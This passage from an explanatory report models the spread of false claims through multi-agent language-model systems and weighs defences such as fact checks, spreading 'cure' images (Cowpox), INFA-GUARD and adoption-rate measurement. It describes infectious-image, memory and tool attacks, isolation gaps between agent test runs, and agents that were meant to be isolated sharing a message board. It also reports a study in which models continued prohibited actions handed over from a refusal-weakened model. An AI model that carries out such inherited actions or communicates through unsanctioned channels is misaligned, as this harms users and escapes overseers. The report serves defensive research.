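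The chance of a lasting outbreak follows from the chance that a line of adoptions ends. Let *q* be the chance that a line started by one agent asserting the variant dies out. Each of its two readers must either reject the claim, with probability 0.3, or adopt it and start a line that dies out, with probability 0.7*q*. Therefore

*q* = (0.3 + 0.7*q*)²

The smallest solution is 0.18, so the variant takes off 82% of the time. For a seed with the original wording, the chance of dying out, *p*, satisfies

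*p* = (0.6 + 0.36*p* + 0.04*q*)²

This gives *p* = 0.80, so only one seed in five takes off. A developer who knew that R was 1.4 but assumed a single wording would expect four in five to take off. Eletreby and colleagues report the same kind of error in their simulations. Models without variants could predict the threshold and final size of an outbreak well but gave wrong estimates of how likely an outbreak was.

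R is also hard to measure in this example, because the original dominates at first:

| Generation | Original | Variant | All new adoptions | Growth since previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.26 |

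In an experiment that ended after three generations, the claim would appear to be dying out. That conclusion would be accurate enough for a team that finishes its task by then, because rewording raises the average number of new adoptions over the first two generations only from 1.44 to 1.49. The later generations matter much more on a large forum that runs for months.

Rewording can also stop a claim that would otherwise spread. Suppose agents adopt the original with probability 0.7 and a garbled variant with probability 0.4. If more than 29% of adopters garble the claim, the diagonal entry for the original falls below 1, and the claim dies out. The effect of rewording therefore depends on how often agents change a false claim and how convincing the changed version is. None of the rewriting experiments above measured both for ordinary factual errors.

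### Hardening against a wording or against a fact

A developer could give every agent a filter that recognises the original wording and prevents 90% of its adoptions. In the example where the claim gets stronger, variant adoptions that come directly from the original would fall from an average of 0.29 per seed to less than 0.01. The filter would be useful against an accidental error that always starts with the same words. But R would remain 1.4, and an attacker could start with the variant.

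The filter also works less well if agents reword a claim separately for each reader. The seed itself can then send the variant to an agent that has never seen the original, and the filter doesn't recognise it.

Checking the underlying fact avoids this problem. If agents compare any statement about the pandas version with the project's files, "the project needs pandas 2" and "confirmed requirement: pandas 2" both fail the check. If the check prevents a share *e* of adoptions of each variant, R falls to 1.4(1 − *e*), which is below 1 when *e* exceeds 0.29.

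A fact check covers only rewordings that keep the same checkable content. If a project file specifies an older version of pandas, "The project may need pandas 2" doesn't directly contradict it, and "use a recent version" may not either. The message-checking program that Xie and colleagues built can catch a paraphrase because it compares claims by meaning, but it may find no claim to compare in a message that relies on pandas 2 without mentioning it. Running the code with the project's actual version would expose the error whatever the messages contained.

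General resistance, such as a warning to distrust unsupported statements, can protect agents against claims that nobody has anticipated, including variants with different content. But agents may also reject true claims, as Gemini-3.6-Flash did when Kanaan and colleagues warned it, and the warning gives little protection against a variant that sounds well supported. A developer could therefore use specific checks for facts that much of the work depends on, such as software versions, and reserve general warnings for agents that read outside material.

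### When are two variants the same claim?

Researchers have to decide which variants to count together before they can measure how far a claim spreads. Adamic and colleagues grouped posts by how many words and phrases they had in common. This method put "No one should die because Obamacare rations their healthcare" in the same group as the original post about affording health care, although the two make opposing political points. Such a method can also separate two messages that mean the same thing.

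For a factual error, it is better to compare meaning than wording. Relying on a claim counts as adopting it, so code that runs only on pandas 2 counts as the same error as the statement "The project needs pandas 2." The instruction "use a recent version" does not, unless the agent then uses version 2.

The measured R depends on whether researchers count the original and reworded claims together. In the example, a researcher who counted only the original wording would find that adoptions multiplied by 0.72 per generation. Each variant that arose from it would look like a new error with no source, so the researcher would also overestimate how often agents make mistakes of their own. Counting both wordings together gives a growth factor that starts at 0.80 and approaches 1.4.

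Too broad a definition causes the opposite error. If two workers independently misread the same tutorial, and one happens to read the other's messages, the researcher may record a transmission that never took place. Counting every mistake about software versions as one claim would make such false records more common and inflate R.

A workable rule is to group variants that the same evidence would refute, then measure how readily agents adopt each one. A single β is enough if the adoption probabilities are similar. If they differ as much as 0.4 and 0.7 do, each variant needs its own row in the matrix, and the researcher also has to record how often agents turn one variant into another.

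## Do agents recover from a false claim, and does the recovery last?

A worker that was misled into writing code for pandas 2 may later find the right version in the project's files and rewrite the code. Another message could mislead it again, depending on how it came to reject pandas 2 and whether its context still contains the reason.

### Four ways to drop a false claim

Xie and colleagues had each agent review and revise its output before sending it, but this rarely removed a false claim that the attacker presented as company policy. At most 5.8% of runs on any of three frameworks ended with a product free of the claim. An agent that rereads its work with the same context still has the same reasons to accept the claim. In LangGraph, review may even have done harm. A bare false claim corrupted 26.7% of the products there despite the review, but no more than 11.7% on any type of task when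 there was no defence.

A peer may instead supply the correction, which then protects the agent for as long as it stays in the agent's context. However, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* shows that agents seldom accept such corrections.

Checking a claim against evidence gives the agent a firmer basis for its belief, and the result can also be stored outside the agent. For example, once the record in Xie and colleagues' message-checking program contains the right pandas version, the program blocks messages that contradict it, even from a sender that has forgotten the correction.

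Clearing an agent's context removes the correction along with the error, so the agent becomes susceptible again. The error can also return from stored memory. In the simulated networks of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, each agent ends a round by summarizing what it has read and concluded in a private memory, which it reads before its next decision. An operator who cleared the messages but kept such a memory could delete the evidence against a claim while keeping the claim itself.

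| How the agent drops the claim | What may protect it afterwards | How it loses that protection |
|---|---|---|
| It rereads its own work | Its reason, if it wrote one down | The reason leaves its context |
| A peer corrects it | The peer's message | The message leaves its context |
| It checks the evidence | The evidence, or a shared record of the result | The evidence leaves its context and no record exists |
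| An operator clears its context | Nothing | |

### How quickly corrections fade

Niu and colleagues build the loss of corrections into their model. Agents move between the four states (susceptible, exposed, infectious and corrected) as follows:

- A susceptible agent becomes exposed when a message brings it the claim.
- An exposed agent either adopts the claim and becomes infectious, or rejects it and becomes corrected.
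- An infectious agent becomes corrected at rate γ, which plays the part of the recovery probability δ.
- A susceptible agent may look up the fact before it meets the claim, at rate *v*, and go straight to corrected.
- A corrected agent loses its correction at rate ω and becomes susceptible again.

Preventive checks multiply R by ω/(*v* + ω), the share of agents without a correction when the claim arrives.

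For the software team, R is 1.8 without preventive checks. If every agent checks the pandas version at a rate of 0.1 per round and loses the answer at a rate of 0.1, half the agents are susceptible at any moment and R is 0.9. If they lose the answer at a rate of 0.4, 80% are susceptible and R is 1.44. The claim dies out only in the first case, although the agents check at the same rate in both.

R falls below 1 only if *v* exceeds 0.8ω, which means each agent holds the correction more than 44% of the time. That 44% is the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R, except that the developer has to keep renewing the immunity. Making a correction last twice as long helps as much as checking twice as readily. It may also be easier, since the developer could copy the answer into the agents' standing instructions.

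If only the supervisor checks, it must hold the correction 69% of the time, the same figure as for its hardening strength. Keeping one agent corrected that often takes about a sixth as many checks as keeping all ten corrected 44% of the time. But during the 31% of the time when the supervisor doesn't hold the correction, the team is as vulnerable as it was before.

If nobody checks in advance, ω has no effect on R, because every agent is susceptible when the claim arrives. It still affects how many agents hold the claim later. Suppose a large population mixes at random, R is 1.8, δ is 0.5, and each agent that drops the claim keeps a correction for a while. The share of agents holding the claim settles at

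(1 − 1/R) × ω/(ω + δ)

| Rate at which agents lose corrections, ω | Long-run share holding the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 (never, as in the SIR model) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| Immediate loss (the SIS model) | 44% |

No experiment has measured ω for language-model agents. Niu and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their simulations, and their experiment with grok-4.3 queried each agent only once, so no agent had a chance to forget. Their model also leaves out stored memory. An agent can return to a false claim stored in its own memory without hearing it again from a misled peer, so errors can keep reappearing even when R is below 1.

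### What a late correction costs

A false claim becomes harder to correct the longer it stands, because other agents build on it. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. By the time the supervisor withdraws its statement about pandas 2, for example, nine workers may have written code that depends on it, and telling them the right version doesn't fix that code.

In one experiment, the later an intervention came, the more erroneous context the agents had already produced. This amount, counted in "polluted rounds", was 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

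These figures show that a later correction leaves more to repair, but not that agents become harder to correct. The measure partly reflects elapsed time, because agents have more opportunity to write something wrong in six steps than in two. The increase also slowed, from 1.9 extra polluted rounds between steps 2 and 4 to 1.0 between steps 4 and 6. In addition, the interventions targeted different roles, an architect at steps 2 and 6 and a quality-assurance engineer at step 4. A better test would give the same agent the same correction at different steps and record whether it accepted the correction and repaired its work.

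There is firmer evidence that finding an error helps little unless something stops the agents from using it. Xie and colleagues ran their checking program at its strictest setting but without the step that blocks a bad message and returns it for rewriting. Only 3.1% of final products were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without a defence, even though the program used nearly five times as many tokens.

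### False claims that outlast their source

Removing the agent that started a false claim doesn't make the other agents drop it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* tested this with 540 invented claims, each placing something in a category it doesn't belong to. In each trial, one fabricator promoted a claim to five honest agents through messages and searchable web articles.

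When asked about the claims without any messages, articles or memory, none of the ten models accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in the network, the honest agents' acceptance rate ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and how the agents were linked. The average was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B.

The researchers withdrew the fabricator after round 5 but left its articles on the web and kept the agents' memories intact. Over the next five rounds, average acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have raised it by at most 2.6 points. This part of the study covered only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't show whether the more resistant models would have dropped the claims.

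A steady average could mean that the agents never reconsidered, or that some dropped the claim while others took it up again, as in the SIS model. In the first case the agents still need a first correction, and in the second they need corrections that last.

The study also compared measures applied from the start with corrections introduced in round 6, after the fabricator had gone:

| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end | Claims accepted by all five |
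|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently, from the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Label marking the original web pages as official, from the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation articles on the web, from round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent, from round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The corrections worked far better than the reminder and the labels, but they addressed the particular claim, while the reminder and the labels were general. The result therefore doesn't show that it is better to wait until the claim has arrived, and a specific warning beforehand might have worked even better. The direct correction probably outperformed the articles because it reached every agent, while an agent saw an article only if it was among its three search results. The trials ended at round 10, so they don't show whether the corrected agents would have relapsed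 later.

### Corrections that spread from agent to agent

A defender who can't reach every agent could release a correction that agents pass on themselves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Cowpox* to counter the infectious images of *Agent Smith*. In *Agent Smith*, an agent retrieves whichever image in its album best matches its recent conversation, and the attacker's image scores higher than any other.

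The defender controls a few agents that use a language model to inspect their own conversations for harmful output. When one of them finds an infectious image, it alters that image, or a harmless one, until the altered image scores slightly higher for retrieval than the infectious one but produces normal answers. Other agents then retrieve this "cure" instead of the attacker's image and send it to their partners. Wu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents more readily than the infectious image converts cured ones.

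With four such agents among 128, the cure removed almost all infections by round 50 but arrived too late to prevent most of them. The ranges below cover four attack settings and two ways of making the cure.

| | Without the cure | With the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Share infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

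Wu and colleagues also raised the number of agents that can produce a cure from 0 to 16. The highest share of agents infected at one time fell from 100% to about 40%, because a larger group of cure-producing agents encounters the infectious image sooner.

The immunity lasts only while the cure remains in an agent's album. Agents with small albums discarded both the infectious image and the cure sooner and became susceptible again, so more of them had been infected at least once by the end. Some resistance carried over to a new attack. When an attacker altered the cure to make a new infectious image and released it in round 65, the second outbreak peaked well below the first.

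Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that the cure only replaces one image that every agent retrieves with another, so the agents' conversations become uniform. They instead have each agent simulate conversations between several invented personas before it talks to a real partner. If the personas keep retrieving the same image and giving similar answers, the agent treats itself as infected. It then deletes its newest image or, for an older infection, repeatedly halves the album to find the image responsible.

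The table shows their results for one attack on two models. Diversity is the variety of images that the agents retrieved over 64 rounds, as a percentage of the variety without an attack.

| Model | Defence | Infected at least once | Highest share infected at one time | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| | Cowpox | 94.5% | 40.6% | 42% |
| | Simulated personas | 0% | 0% | 100% |
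| InternVL2-8B | None | 100% | 92.2% | 14% |
| | Cowpox | 100% | 74.2% | 18% |
| | Simulated personas | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The objection holds up, since diversity stayed low under Cowpox on both models. The infection figures are less fair to compare. Ma and colleagues' method runs on every agent and often removed the attacker's images before the first conversation, whereas Cowpox is meant for a defender who controls only a few agents and has to wait for the infection to reach one of them. Simulating four personas also doubled the running time. On InternVL2-8B, Ma and colleagues' method also cut diversity by nearly half without a single recorded infection, perhaps because it deletes some harmless images. In a separate test, it removed 97.7% of infectious images and kept 80.6% of harmless ones.

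A cured agent has some protection until it discards the cure, but an agent that deletes the infectious image is as susceptible as before, so it has to keep checking.

Neither result carries over directly to an ordinary false claim. Uniform answers are a sign of infection when agents should be discussing different pictures, but all ten agents in the software team should name the same pandas version. A correction that makes them agree does no harm if it is right, though a wrong one that spread as easily as a cure would be a worse problem than most errors. Agents also have no built-in reason to pass on a factual correction. A worker that has fixed its code may never mention the version again, much as many of the misled agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not mention the false answer.

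If corrections do spread, it matters where they start. Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi studied this for people in *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2011). In their model, a false campaign and a truthful one compete, and each person keeps whichever version they adopt first. Finding the best people to start the truthful campaign is computationally intractable in general, but starting with the best-connected people did about as well as a method that needs more computation in most of their experiments. Because nobody in the model changes their mind, the truthful campaign can only protect people whom the false one hasn't yet convinced. Speed matters less for Cowpox, because its cure also works on agents that are already infected.

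### Treating attackers and misled agents differently

A defence that removes the attacker also has to deal with the honest agents that already repeat the claim. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first compared treating only the attackers with also treating the agents they had misled. After three rounds, when only the attackers were treated, attacks that planted false memories succeeded 11 percentage points more often, and attacks through the agents' tools succeeded 30 points more often.

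In every round, their defence uses a neural network to estimate how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to have been misled. The estimates are based on how the agent's replies have changed and on its neighbours, since an agent can only have been misled by another agent whose replies it reads. The defence replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of an agent that seems trustworthy. A suspected victim keeps its place, and a language model removes the harmful content from its reply.

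With agents built on GPT-4o-mini, INFA-GUARD cut the success rate of memory attacks from 38.3% to 6.1%, while G-Safeguard, a defence that looks only for the original attackers, cut it to 18.0%. For tool attacks, INFA-GUARD cut the rate from 67.5% to 2.1%, and G-Safeguard cut it to 13.1%. The gap was much smaller for attacks through the agents' prompts, and the two defences tied on mathematics questions. INFA-GUARD also detects attackers differently, so these results don't show how much of its advantage comes from treating misled agents.

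Editing a misled agent's reply protects whoever reads it but doesn't give the agent a reason to drop the false claim. Zhou and colleagues expect such agents to recover as accurate messages come to dominate what they read. In the software team, a misled worker reads only the supervisor's messages, so its recovery would depend on the next one.

### Prevention or faster recovery for the same budget

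Halving β lowers R as much as doubling δ does, and preventive checks are a third way to lower it. Niu and colleagues leave open how to divide a budget between prevention and correction, but the answer for a simple case follows from their formula.

Suppose the developer of the software team can add 0.2 either to the rate of preventive checks, which starts at zero, or to the recovery probability, which starts at 0.5. The second option always lowers R from 1.8 to 1.29. The value of the first depends on how long corrections last:

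| Rate at which agents lose corrections, ω | R with preventive checks | R with faster recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.29 |

If preventive and corrective checks use the same resources, preventive ones are better when ω is below δ, meaning that a correction lasts longer than an adoption. If preventive checks use *c* times as many resources per unit, they are better only when *c*ω is below δ. At ω = 0.1, this means they must use less than five times as many. A developer who doesn't know which of twenty facts will go wrong has to check all twenty in advance, whereas a failed test may identify the faulty one. Preventive checks are therefore best for a few facts that much of the work depends on.

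R leaves out several other differences between preventing adoptions and speeding recovery:

- **One-way pipelines.** In the five-agent chain, halving the adoption probability of 0.9 cuts the chance that a claim planted in the first agent reaches the last from 66% to 4%. Faster recovery does nothing, because each agent passes on its work once and has no later round in which to retract it.
- **Agents that rarely recover.** In Xie and colleagues' undefended LangGraph runs, adoptions grew by about 65% per round at first. Halving β would reduce this to 28%, but doubling δ from 0.08 would reduce it only to 57%.
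- **Dense networks.** An agent can't recover faster than once per round. If all ten agents in the software team read one another, R is still 2.7 when δ is 1, so the developer has to lower β as well.
- **The kind of harm.** If R is 0.9 in a large network, one seed leads to about ten adoptions including itself, whether the developer halved β or doubled δ. With the faster recovery, each adoption lasts half as long. This is valuable if the harm builds up over time, as when workers keep adding code for the wrong version, but useless if one action deletes a database.

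When a claim has already spread, preventing new adoptions leaves existing ones in place, and correcting the misled agents becomes the priority.

Xie and colleagues intended their checking program both to prevent agents from adopting false claims and to help them recover, but the fitted values show only prevention. In AutoGen, the strictest setting lowered the infection rate β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents with the false claim at the end fell from 76% to 8%. The estimated recovery rate δ fell from 0.10 to zero. It also fell to zero in LangGraph, where few adoptions were left to recover from.

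The developer could put the right pandas version in every agent's standing instructions. The agents would then have the correction before the false claim arrived, and they wouldn't lose it when an operator cleared their messages. The developer would have to update the instructions whenever the project changed version. In Xie and colleagues' tests of six frameworks, the false claim was an outdated notice in one agent's standing instructions, and it reached every agent in five of the six.

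## How can the risk be estimated for a particular agent network?

In the software team example, the values of β (0.3) and δ (0.5) are invented, and the links are simple enough to draw by hand. The developer of a real network has to measure the links and both probabilities.

### Finding out who reads whom

The text that each model receives is a better guide to which agents communicate than a design diagram, which shows only the intended links. The developer can give every message, file and memory entry an identifier, then record which identifiers are in an agent's context each time the program calls the model. The share of rounds in which one agent's output appears in another's context measures the strength of the link between them. If a summary doesn't carry the identifiers of all the texts it summarises, the log can't be used to trace claims back through it.

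The log also has to cover whole runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to their origins and found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In 26 of the runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed, so finding one origin doesn't always explain the failure.

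Shared files, message boards and stored memories need their own nodes on the map, because each can act as a hub. How long an entry stays there matters as much as how many agents read it. Suppose each agent that adopts a claim writes it once into the software team's notes file, and each of the other nine agents reads the file once per round, with a 10% chance of adopting the claim each time. If the entry stays for five rounds, an average of 3.7 agents adopt the claim from it. If the program clears the file after every round, the average is 0.9, and the claim dies out unless it also spreads through messages.

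### Paths between supposedly separate runs

Some links between agents don't appear in the design. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, published by researchers at Tencent Zhuque Lab in September 2026, includes an audit of 14 deployments of software for testing agents. Such software runs many agents at once on separate tasks, usually in containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine. The researchers read the source code and default settings to look for paths between runs, then tested some of these paths.

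With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for coding agents, two containers shared a network. Researchers placed three newly generated random markers in one container and read all three from the other. An attempt to read the markers before they were sent had failed, so they must have travelled between the containers. Switching off the receiver's network stopped the transfer. Harbor, another program, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of request timed out.

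The audit also found other kinds of path. WebArena, a test for agents that use websites, can give several runs the same web application and accounts, so one agent could leave text there for another. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, one attempt at a task could overwrite another attempt's workspace.

These paths are possible, but the audit doesn't show that agents use them. The researchers supplied the network address and ran no language models. They also chose which deployments to examine, so the results don't indicate how common such paths are. But agents can find unintended channels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared a message board in July 2026.

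A developer can repeat the marker test on any system by writing a new marker in one run and trying to read it from other runs, including later ones, since files and databases may outlast the run that wrote them. If another run can read the marker, the developer can check the logs to see whether agents have ever read one another's text by that route.

### Measuring adoption

To estimate β for a link, the developer can plant a harmless false claim in one agent's message and see whether the agent reading it adopts the claim. This is best done in a copy of the system, where mistakes have no consequences. The claim should be plausible but contain an unusual detail, such as an invented row count for a data file, so that the developer can recognise it later. The developer should also question that agent in a separate call, because agents often accept a claim without mentioning it.

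With *n* independent trials, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(β(1 − β)/*n*)

If β is 0.3, 81 trials give an estimate within 0.1 of the true value about 95% of the time. In the ten-agent star, R is 6β when δ is 0.5, so a β between 0.2 and 0.4 means an R between 1.2 and 2.4. R is above 1 throughout this range, so the claim will multiply at first, but the protection required varies widely. If the developer hardens all ten agents equally, hardening must prevent more than 17% of adoptions when R is 1.2 and more than 58% when R is 2.4.

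δ has to be measured as well, by following agents that have adopted the claim and counting how often they drop it. If δ is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, the possible range for R widens to between 1.0 and 3.0. Values near the threshold take many more trials to settle. If β were really 0.2, the developer would need about 550 trials to establish that R is above 1, even with δ known exactly.

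Testing one claim 81 times doesn't count as 81 independent trials, because some claims are more convincing than others and an agent that accepts a claim once may accept it every time. Nine claims tested nine times each may be worth only nine trials, which would give a margin of error of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Reusing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can also make trials less independent. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions were correlated when the questions shared a seed or a set of worked examples, but not when each answer was drawn independently.

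### Why each pair of agent types needs its own estimate

Xie and colleagues fitted one β to a whole network, which can give the wrong R if agents respond differently to one another. Suppose workers adopt 55% of the supervisor's false claims, and the supervisor adopts 5% of theirs. With equal numbers of trials in both directions, the pooled estimate of β is 30%, which implies an R of 1.8. But a claim has to travel in both directions to keep circulating, so R depends on the square root of 0.55 × 0.05 and is actually about 1.0.

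Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, show how to measure such differences. They had seven open models classify short texts, first alone and then after reading a peer model's opposing answer and explanation. They repeated each step ten times per text and calculated how far the peer's answer had shifted the probabilities of the model's answers. A score of 0 means no shift towards the peer's answer, and 1 means a complete shift.

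The receiving model mattered more than the sending one. Among the larger models, average scores varied about twice as much between receivers as between senders. On sarcasm detection, Gemma-27B scored 0.89 as a receiver and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.28. An agent's consistency when working alone did not predict its resistance, since Gemma-27B had given the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts.

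Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. When Qwen-72B read Llama-70B's answer, Qwen-72B's score was 0.13 with its own earlier answer in the prompt and 0.76 without it. Llama-70B's score hardly changed when the researchers removed its earlier answer. A β measured with a simplified prompt may therefore be far from the β of the working system.

Five types of agent make 25 ordered pairs, including pairs of the same type, so 81 trials for each pair would take 2,025 runs. Receivers seem to differ more than senders, so a developer who can't do that many runs could start by testing every receiving type with one or two senders. The developer should still test the most heavily used links directly, because the experiment covered only a single exchange on two-choice questions.

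### Mistakes that agents share without passing them on

β would be easier to estimate from the logs of ordinary work, by counting how often an agent makes an error after reading the output of a peer that made the same error. That count can be much too high, because it includes errors that two agents picked up separately from the same misleading tutorial.

Agents may also make the same mistake without sharing a document, whether they are built on the same model or on different ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Meta models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if each chose randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement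 tended to be higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

Sociologists have the same difficulty with people. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why someone might jump off a bridge after a friend does. The friend's example may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because both like taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining the friend prevents the second jump only if the friend's example would have caused it. Similarly, hardening the supervisor doesn't prevent an error that every worker picks up from the tutorial.

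Knowing who acted first isn't enough to distinguish influence from similarity. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which similar people tended to become friends but didn't influence one another. A person's behaviour could still be predicted from what their friends had done earlier. They prove that, in general, records of friendships and behaviour alone can't separate influence from unobserved similarity without strong assumptions. A developer has better records than a sociologist, including each agent's model, instructions and documents, but the tendencies a model acquired in training don't appear in any log.

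A developer can, however, run the experiment that sociologists usually can't. It requires two groups of runs with the same model, instructions, documents and tasks, in which only one group receives the false claim. Suppose 10% of unexposed agents make the error and 40% of exposed ones do. If exposure acts only on the 90% that would otherwise have been right, then

0.4 = 0.1 + 0.9β

and β is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 33%. Leaving out the unexposed group would give a β of 40% and an R of 2.4 in the star, instead of 2.0. The second group also brings its own sampling error. With 81 runs in each, the margin on β is about 13 percentage points.

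A developer can also test whether a peer's message caused a past error by restoring the agent's context from the log, deleting the message and running the agent again several times. If the agent usually makes the error anyway, the message probably wasn't the cause.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure shared mistakes across a whole network before connecting the agents. Each model answers every question five times independently, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the measure is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. If agents that have never communicated often give the same wrong answer to some questions, a matching error on those questions is weak evidence that one agent passed it to another.

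### Safe alone, unsafe after a handoff

Testing only unexposed agents can be just as misleading. The Tencent researchers gave agents 20 simulated office and technical tasks under three conditions: a normal request, a direct request for a prohibited action, and unfinished work in which a previous agent was about to take that action. A model modified to weaken its refusals had written the unfinished work. The researchers told the new agent "Continue" and recorded whether it carried out the prohibited action.

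| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts something harmful may therefore still continue it. Refusing direct requests did not guarantee that an agent would refuse to continue harmful work either, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm more than twice as often when it inherited the work as when it was asked directly. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the content of the inherited work also mattered. When given only part of the unfinished work, it caused harm in 6 of 22 cases that included a complete command and in none of the 38 that broke off during text or reasoning.

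The percentages are rough because each model attempted each task once per condition. Even if no harm occurs in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The tests also concern unsafe plans, and an agent may respond differently to a false statement about a software version.

The tests don't show an outbreak, since each one ended after a single handoff. If every agent that followed the plan also passed it on, and 40% of agents followed it, R would exceed 1 once each agent handed its work to more than 2.5 others. If 95% followed it, slightly more than one other would be enough. The researchers didn't test whether agents pass the plan on. The runs without harm can't be used to estimate recovery, because some of those agents timed out or never finished the task.

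### Estimating a whole matrix of influence

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried to measure every pairwise influence in a network of three copies of DeepSeek-chat. Liu studied the spread of preferences for certain ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. Each agent chose among five strategies according to a set of weights. Another agent compared pairs of its answers for 20 rounds, and the strategy behind the preferred answer gained weight. Liu then measured how far the weights had moved, relative to their original size, and entered the results for all six ordered pairs of agents in a matrix.

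The entries ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, but much of this may be noise. When Liu replaced the judging agent with coin flips, the weights still moved by an average of 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real judges. With six pairs in each group, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The measure counts any movement as influence, whatever its direction, so random changes don't cancel out.

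Liu reports a spectral radius of 1.39 and interprets values well above 1 as a sign that preferences will cascade through a fully linked network. But the matrix has a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, so its spectral radius is above 1 whenever all the agents influence one another even slightly. Without those entries, the spectral radius is 0.39. Liu's method would give a spectral radius of 1.27 for a matrix filled with the coin-flip average, even though no preference had spread.

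Preferences that the agents already share also complicate the result. The spectral radius was 1.50 when Liu gave all three agents neutral instructions and 1.30 when they had different preferences, a difference Liu attributes to what the copies already had in common. A developer measuring the spread of false claims could reuse the pair-by-pair design and the random control, but should measure the change in an agent's chance of adopting one particular claim. Because that change can be negative as well as positive, noise averages out over many trials.

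### Ranking agents when the estimates are uncertain

An error in β doesn't necessarily change which agents to harden. If every link has the same β, doubling it doubles R whichever agents the developer protects, so the order of priority among agents stays the same. That order can change if some links are stronger than others, or if the map is missing links.

Suppose one of the software team's nine workers maintains the documentation. Because the logs are incomplete, the developer can't tell whether this worker also exchanges text directly with the other eight. The developer is also unsure whether the supervisor adopts a worker's claim with probability 0.3 or 0.03. All other adoption probabilities are 0.3, and δ is 0.5.

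| Documentation agent linked to the other workers? | Chance that a worker convinces the supervisor | R without hardening | R with supervisor hardened | R with documentation agent hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.3 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.70 |
| No | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Yes | 0.3 | 2.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Yes | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 0.54 |

Hardening both agents makes R 0 in all four cases. If the developer can afford to harden only one, the supervisor is the better choice without the extra links, and the documentation agent is at least as good with them. The developer therefore needs better logs to decide between them, not more trials on the supervisor.

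With more agents, a program can do the same over thousands of versions of the network. It builds each version by drawing every adoption probability at random from its plausible range and including each doubtful link with the probability the evidence suggests. For each version, the program finds the group of agents whose hardening lowers R most within the budget. If the team works for only a few rounds, the program can minimise the expected number of adoptions instead. The developer then hardens the agents that appear in the best group in nearly every version. If the best group varies widely between versions, the developer can look for the uncertain link or probability that changes it and measure that next, or give every agent weaker protection, which requires no ranking.
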